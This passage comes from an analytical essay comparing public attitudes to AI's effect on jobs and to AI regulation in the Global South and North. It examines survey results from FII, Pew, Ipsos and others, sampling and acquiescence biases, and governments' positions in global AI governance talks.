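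India's case also suggests that using AI does not necessarily make people comfortable with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists India among the countries where many employees use AI at work. But between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points, the largest increase in any country surveyed, while the share who were excited about it rose by only 2.

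The divide exists even among users of the same product. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which reports on the same interviews, about 18 percent of users in Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America raised concerns about jobs and the economy, compared with 25 percent in North America. South Asia, at 21.5 percent, was close to Western Europe's 22.5 percent. Anthropic suggests that AI may still seem a distant threat where few workplaces have adopted it.

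What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. Among Claude users, 47 percent of entrepreneurs, small business owners and other independent workers described real economic gains from AI, compared with 14 percent of employees of organisations. Hopes of using AI to start or expand a business were especially common in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America.

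Self-employment is common in developing countries. A dressmaker who uses AI to advertise gets work from it, while an office clerk sees it do work he used to do. This could explain why people in developing countries expect more new jobs than people in the North do, without expecting fewer job losses. But the evidence comes from people who kept using Claude and chose to be interviewed, so it probably leaves out those whose businesses failed.

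### Comparing the explanations across countries

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) made the most direct attempt to separate the causes. It used national averages from the same 47-country survey, which questioned 48,340 adults online between November 2024 and January 2025. People in emerging economies were more willing to accept and trust AI. Accounting for how democratic each country was reduced this difference by 35 to 40 percent. Adding age, sex, education, national income and people's knowledge of AI made it small or statistically insignificant.

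People in less democratic countries accepted AI more. The researchers suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions by the authorities may mind such decisions less when a computer makes them. The table shows how the link between democracy and acceptance weakens as the researchers allow for other differences. Democracy is scored from 0 to 10 and acceptance from 1 to 7.

| Taken into account | Change in acceptance for each extra point of democracy | Differences between countries explained |
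|---|---|---|
| Democracy only | −0.133 | 49% |
| Democracy, population and income | −0.066 | 78% |
| Democracy and AI knowledge, skills and training | −0.034 | 88% |
| All of these | −0.046 | 92% |

About two-thirds of the apparent effect of democracy disappears in the last row. The remaining effect is modest, with a five-point rise on the democracy scale lowering acceptance by less than a quarter of a point. The link persisted when the researchers used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

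The study is better at showing that the causes overlap than at ranking them. It covers 47 countries and uses 11 explanatory measures in its fullest version, and rich countries tend to be more democratic and have older, more educated populations. Emerging economies are also defined mostly by income, so including income removes much of the difference to be explained. The measure of AI skills relies partly on people's own estimates, and those who rate themselves generously may also rate AI generously. The outcome studied was acceptance of AI, not expectations about jobs.

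Studies of individuals do not settle what explains the difference either. In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, Rice and Wu analysed the answers of 32,330 adults in 20 economies. The share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43 to 85 percent. Education, trust in institutions and support for science were related to people's views, but Flanders and Nungsari describe most of these effects as small, with meaningful differences between economies.

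### People missing from online panels

Joining an online panel requires a device, an internet connection, spare time and usually the ability to read. In poorer countries, people who have all of these tend to live in cities and to have more schooling than average. Many others cannot afford to take part. In many poorer countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15 percent of the average person's budget, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

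Quotas only partly correct for this. A pollster who needs 20 rural women over 50 in Kenya will find them among those who are online, and these women are more likely to be retired teachers than farmers.

The people missing from the survey may be more worried about AI. In *Will AI Take My Job?*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed answers given by 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023, and found that people with less education were more likely to fear that AI or robots would take jobs. In Pew's survey, less-educated people were more often unsure, but Pew asked about jobs nationwide, while most of the Latin American questions were about people's own jobs.

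If the survey represents 60 percent of Southern adults, the people it missed cannot explain the whole gap between South and North. The Institute reported that 43 percent of the represented group are doubters, which is 25.8 percent of all Southern adults. Even if every missing adult were also a doubter, the South's share would reach only about 66 percent, below the North's 70 percent.

Including the people missing from the survey could halve the gap between South and North if about 77 percent of them were doubters, which would raise the Southern share to 56.5 percent. The missing people would then be more pessimistic than people in the North. The 77 percent estimate depends on how many people the survey represents, which nobody knows exactly.

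| Southern adults represented | Doubters among the rest needed to halve the gap | Doubters among the rest needed to close it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 60% | 77% | Impossible |
| 40% | 66% | 88% |

People missing from the survey could account for the whole gap only if the survey represented less than about 53 percent of Southern adults. These figures assume that the Northern result is right and that the Southern adults the survey represents would answer as its respondents did. If people who join survey panels like technology more than their equally educated neighbours, the 43 percent is too low even for city dwellers with degrees.

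### Agreement that looks like optimism

The calculation also assumes that respondents meant their answers. Agreeing with the 2025 FII statement on quality jobs counted as hope, so a country looks more optimistic if its respondents tend to agree with any statement, a habit called acquiescence. If acquiescence is more common in the South, it widens the measured gap.

In the simplest case, some people agree with everything and the rest answer sincerely. If 20 percent of Southern respondents and 5 percent of Northern ones always agreed, removing them would lower the share who agreed from 57 to 46 percent in the South and from 30 to 26 percent in the North. The gap would shrink from 27 points to about 20. To explain the whole gap this way, 39 percent of Southern respondents and no Northern ones would have to agree with everything, which is hard to believe.

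Ipsos's predictions survey also suggests that acquiescence is not the main cause. A habit of agreeing should have made people in developing countries more likely than people in rich countries to predict both many job losses and many new jobs, but the gap was large only for new jobs. People in developing countries may still have really expected fewer losses, with acquiescence hiding the difference.

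In the Latin American surveys that Cremaschi and colleagues studied, agreeing meant expressing fear. Across the four years they studied, 63 percent of people agreed with statements that AI or robots would take jobs. In 2018, when the statement covered the respondent's own job or a relative's, about 84 percent agreed. Agreement was lower in 2020 and 2023, when the statement covered only the respondent's job, and the researchers think the change in wording may be part of the reason.

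A split-wording test would measure acquiescence directly. The pollster would randomly give half the respondents in each country the original statement and the other half its reverse, that AI will destroy more quality jobs than it creates. If everyone takes a side and answers sincerely, the percentages who agree with each statement should add up to about 100.

Suppose 57 percent of Southern respondents agree with the original statement and 60 percent agree with its reverse. These add up to 117 percent, so about 17 percent would agree with either version. Suppose the Northern figures are 30 and 72 percent, which add up to 102. Averaging the share who agree with the original and the share who disagree with the reverse gives a fairer estimate of optimism, 48.5 percent in the South and 29 percent in the North. The gap would then be about 20 points instead of 27.

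People who expect AI to create and destroy equal numbers of good jobs would disagree with both statements, which would hide some of the acquiescence. The pollster could ask a third group to choose between more jobs created, more destroyed, about the same number of each and "don't know". The FII survey has nearly 1,900 respondents per country, enough for three groups of about 600. Assigning respondents to the groups at random would make the comparison between them sound, even though the online sample isn't random.

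## Support for regulating AI in both groups

The 2026 FII survey found that people in both the Global South and the Global North want AI regulated, although the two groups disagree about its effect on good jobs. These findings are compatible, because people may want safeguards on a technology they expect to use every day, or may fear harms unrelated to work. It is less clear how firm the support is, because the most detailed figures come from a single country and pollsters often ask about rules without mentioning their downsides.

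### Global rules, final decisions and national AI

In Saudi Arabia, 83 percent of respondents favoured global rules for AI and 79 percent opposed letting AI take final decisions in sensitive fields, according to Al Eqtisadiah. If everyone answered both questions, at least 62 percent held both views. The newspaper compared several other Saudi results with the world average, but not these two. The percentages for the world, the South and the North will have to come from the full report. Support may therefore differ a good deal between the South and the North, since 85 percent in one and 55 percent in the other would both be majorities.

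Among Saudi respondents, 72 percent expected robots to become a normal part of daily life within the next decade, and 67 percent accepted their use in caring for elderly people. The 79 percent objected only to AI making the final decision in sensitive fields, which does not rule out an advisory role. Al Eqtisadiah did not list these fields, so respondents may have had different ones in mind, such as courts or weapons.

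The National reported that calls for regulation were growing. Confirming that would take answers to the same question from at least two editions.

In the 2025 edition, 77 percent of respondents worldwide thought their country should develop its own AI instead of depending on foreign systems, according to the FII Institute's press release *Global Citizens Call for Action as Cost of Living Crisis Deepens* (2025). The release did not give separate figures for the South and the North, but the Institute's method of averaging sets a minimum for each. It gave each of the 13 Northern and 19 Southern countries equal weight, so at least 61 percent of Southern respondents must have agreed, even if everyone in the North did. The minimum for the North is 43 percent.

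The release's title also said demand was growing for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to build and control its own AI, but the text gave a figure for only one year. The Institute, whose conference introduces investors to AI projects, said the results aligned closely with that year's focus on AI infrastructure.

### Why hopeful people may want rules

People who expect AI to create good jobs probably also expect to encounter it at work, at the clinic and in their children's schools, so they have more reason to care about its safety than people who think it will come to nothing. They can support strict rules for AI and still want to use it.

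Many people expect to use AI more. In the Ipsos AI Monitor, 54 percent of people said products and services using AI had already changed their lives, and 66 percent expected a greater impact in the next three to five years. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa*, an article on the 2025 FII survey, reports that 92 percent of Nigerians and Ghanaians said AI mattered in their daily lives.

People can also be hopeful about jobs but fear other effects of AI. Ipsos's *World Affairs & Security Report 2026* found that 66 percent of people across 30 countries believed an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity. The fear that such a system could escape human control was among the fastest-growing in the survey. Disinformation worried 77 percent and hacking 76 percent, and although neither requires AI, AI can make both cheaper to carry out.

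Other fears concern money and power. As Lippert reported, Pew's 37-country survey found pessimism about AI's effect on economic inequality as well as on jobs. Someone could expect plenty of good jobs and still think most of the profit will go to a few companies. In the 2025 FII survey, 80 percent expected big technology companies to put profit before safety and 51 percent doubted that AI would bring a net gain in quality jobs, so many of the people who expected good jobs must have distrusted the companies.

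A large majority for regulating AI in the South would not show that hope about jobs there is shallow, because many respondents could hold both views. At most 57 percent of Southern respondents in 2026 expected a net gain in quality jobs. If the share was 57 percent and, hypothetically, 80 percent of Southern respondents favoured regulation, at least 37 percent would be both hopeful about jobs and in favour of regulation.

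### Four demands that share one word

"Regulation" can mean at least four things, and a person may want one without the others. The table shows which of these the published FII results cover and what each could mean for a hypothetical bank in Bogotá that uses AI to decide who gets a loan.

| Demand | Possible rule for the bank | Published FII result |
|---|---|---|
| Global rules | Every AI developer, wherever it is based, must test a model before selling it to the bank | 83% in favour in Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
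| National law | Colombia requires the bank to give rejected applicants a reason | None |
| Human control over decisions | A loan officer must take the final decision | 79% in Saudi Arabia against AI taking final decisions in sensitive fields, 2026 |
| Protection of workers | The bank must retrain or compensate loan officers before replacing them | None |

The Institute asked about global rules and human control. The published results contain nothing on national law or protecting workers, although the unpublished questionnaire may have included more. The question about national AI doesn't measure support for national regulation, because a country can build its own AI without regulating it, or regulate AI that it buys from abroad.

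Human control over AI can be compatible with large job losses. Suppose a bank has ten loan officers who each assess 12 applications a day, 120 in all. If AI prepares every decision and an officer needs ten minutes to check and sign it, one officer can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, so three officers are enough. A person still makes every decision, but seven people have lost their jobs. The 79 percent in Saudi Arabia therefore can't be counted as supporters of rules to protect workers.

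*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) provides better evidence on national law and workplace rules. It describes a survey of 11 countries in spring 2024, in which majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom.

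The survey also presented scenarios in which AI had different effects on jobs and profits. Demand for strict workplace rules was highest when AI eliminated jobs without raising firms' profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum, including among supporters of the radical right.

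Hope about jobs seems to weaken support for strict workplace rules on AI. If people in developing countries reason the same way, their greater hope for new jobs should make them less keen on such rules than people in the North, without affecting their views on weapons or disinformation. The FII results can't show whether this is true. Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey is also a doubtful guide to the South, since the countries at both ends of its range are in the FII Institute's Northern group.

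### Trust in governments and companies

People may want AI regulated without trusting their own government to do it. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, the share who trusted their government to regulate AI ranged from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India. Respondents who say they support global rules may therefore want different things. A Greek who distrusts the national government may want European or global rules in place of national ones, while an Indian who is content with a national law may support global rules as an addition to it.

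In Saudi Arabia, 83 percent of respondents wanted global rules and 83 percent trusted government bodies in a crisis, so at least 66 percent must have done both. Saudi support for global rules therefore does not come mainly from distrust of the state, though people who trust government bodies in a crisis may not trust them to regulate AI.

Trust in AI also varied widely between countries in Gallup's 2026 survey, as Diego-Rosell reported.

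In Europe, people also distrust large technology companies. Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) appeared on 2 December, while the European Union was considering looser rules. Meta, which owns Facebook, already argues that it has a "legitimate interest" under EU data protection law that lets it train AI on Europeans' public posts. The proposed change would write that argument into law.

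In 2023 the United States and the EU both presented themselves as leaders in setting AI standards. By 2025 many governments wanted lighter rules to encourage innovation. In a six-country survey, however, Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues found that citizens did not favour deregulation or unchecked AI innovation (*Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, 2025).

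### Support when rules have a cost

Nearly everyone supports rules when the question doesn't mention the trade-offs. The 83 percent in Saudi Arabia who support regulating AI could include both people who would accept slower growth in exchange for safer AI and people who would drop their support if they lost a useful app.

A survey for FGS Global's *Radar Pulse* did include a trade-off, and 63 percent of the public still thought AI safety should take precedence over the global AI race. This view was held as firmly in the United States as in Canada, Europe and Japan. The gap between this figure and the Saudi 83 percent doesn't show how much a trade-off reduces support, because the questions and the countries were different. Most households would also notice their country falling behind in the AI race less than a higher price or a lost job.

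FGS Global, a communications consultancy, did the research to help companies influence the debate about AI. It reported that 37 percent of respondents viewed AI more positively after hearing about its practical benefits. The share was 46 percent in the United States and 44 percent in Germany. These figures measure views of AI rather than of rules, but opinions that change so easily may also change when a government explains what a particular rule would prevent or delay.

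Sacchi and Buzzelli's scenarios support the objection more directly. People's demand for strict workplace rules depended heavily on how AI would affect employment, so a single percentage for "regulation" hides how much of the support is conditional. But the scenarios also show that people can weigh a trade-off when a pollster describes one.

These surveys provide little information about the costs that matter most in poorer countries. Suppose a government requires a $100,000 safety test for every AI tutor. A tutor with 100,000 pupils can cover the cost with $1 from each, but one with 5,000 pupils needs $20 from each. If both tutors otherwise cost $5 per pupil, as Rori did in Ghana, the rule could put the smaller one out of business. A parent might reasonably support safety testing in general but oppose this test.

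Danish cites an estimate that countries will commit around $1.3 trillion by 2030 to building national AI, with domestic data centres, locally trained models, independent supply chains and skilled workers. This is about half of the $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates it would cost to close the digital divide by the same year. A poor country that can't afford both would have to choose between its own AI model and getting more of its people online. The 77 percent who wanted national AI were choosing between domestic and foreign systems, and there is no mention of this trade-off in the Institute's summary of the question.

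### What developing countries ask for in international talks

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for respect for data sovereignty, which usually means that a country controls the data its people and institutions produce. He also called for transparent "glass-box" safety rules and clear human values in AI. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), a summary of the session, also reports that Brazil warned about AI's dual nature.

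Developing countries also want a larger role in writing AI rules. Governments discuss AI at the United Nations, the G20, BRICS and elsewhere. The South Centre's policy brief *Global AI Governance* argues that having so many forums has reduced the South's participation. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow them all. The brief favours stronger processes at the UN, where every country has a seat, and says developing countries should keep their "policy space", the freedom to choose laws that suit their own development.

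In a paper for the same organisation, Danish suggests that governments could use that freedom to combine broad laws on risks common to all industries with specific rules for the industries where AI matters most, then adjust both as they learn what works. He warns that acting too quickly exposes people to known and unknown risks from AI, while acting too slowly may stifle innovation and miss the gains. The paper presents his own views, not those of the organisation's member states.

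New York University's Center on International Cooperation, a think tank, has proposed a plan for the UN talks that is meant to reconcile global rules with national freedom. Its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends one framework agreement with annexes that governments would negotiate. Governments would share scientific expertise and a common method of evaluating the most advanced models, spread access to AI more fairly, and make national rules work together without replacing them. Developing countries may not accept the plan as it stands.

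Countries in the Global South may also disagree with one another. Guan, in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that these countries are not a single bloc and have very different capabilities. Saudi Arabia and Senegal are both in the FII Institute's Southern group, but only Saudi Arabia has a large sovereign wealth fund to spend on data centres. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two leading AI powers as moving further apart, which makes a global agreement harder still.

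The governments' requests match public opinion most closely on national AI, which at least 61 percent of Southern respondents wanted in 2025. They match it less closely on global rules. Respondents who favour such rules may be thinking of limits on American and Chinese companies, while their governments also want to avoid limits on themselves. An agreement could satisfy both the public and governments if it imposed strict duties on the developers of the most advanced models and left most other uses to national law.

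Modi's appeal for human values overlaps with the Saudi opposition to final decisions by AI on the issue of human control, but it is less demanding, because a developer can train a model to follow certain values and still let it decide who gets a loan.

The published FII results do not show whether people share their governments' wish for fairer access to AI. The survey was online, so it left out people without internet access, who have the most to gain from fairer access.
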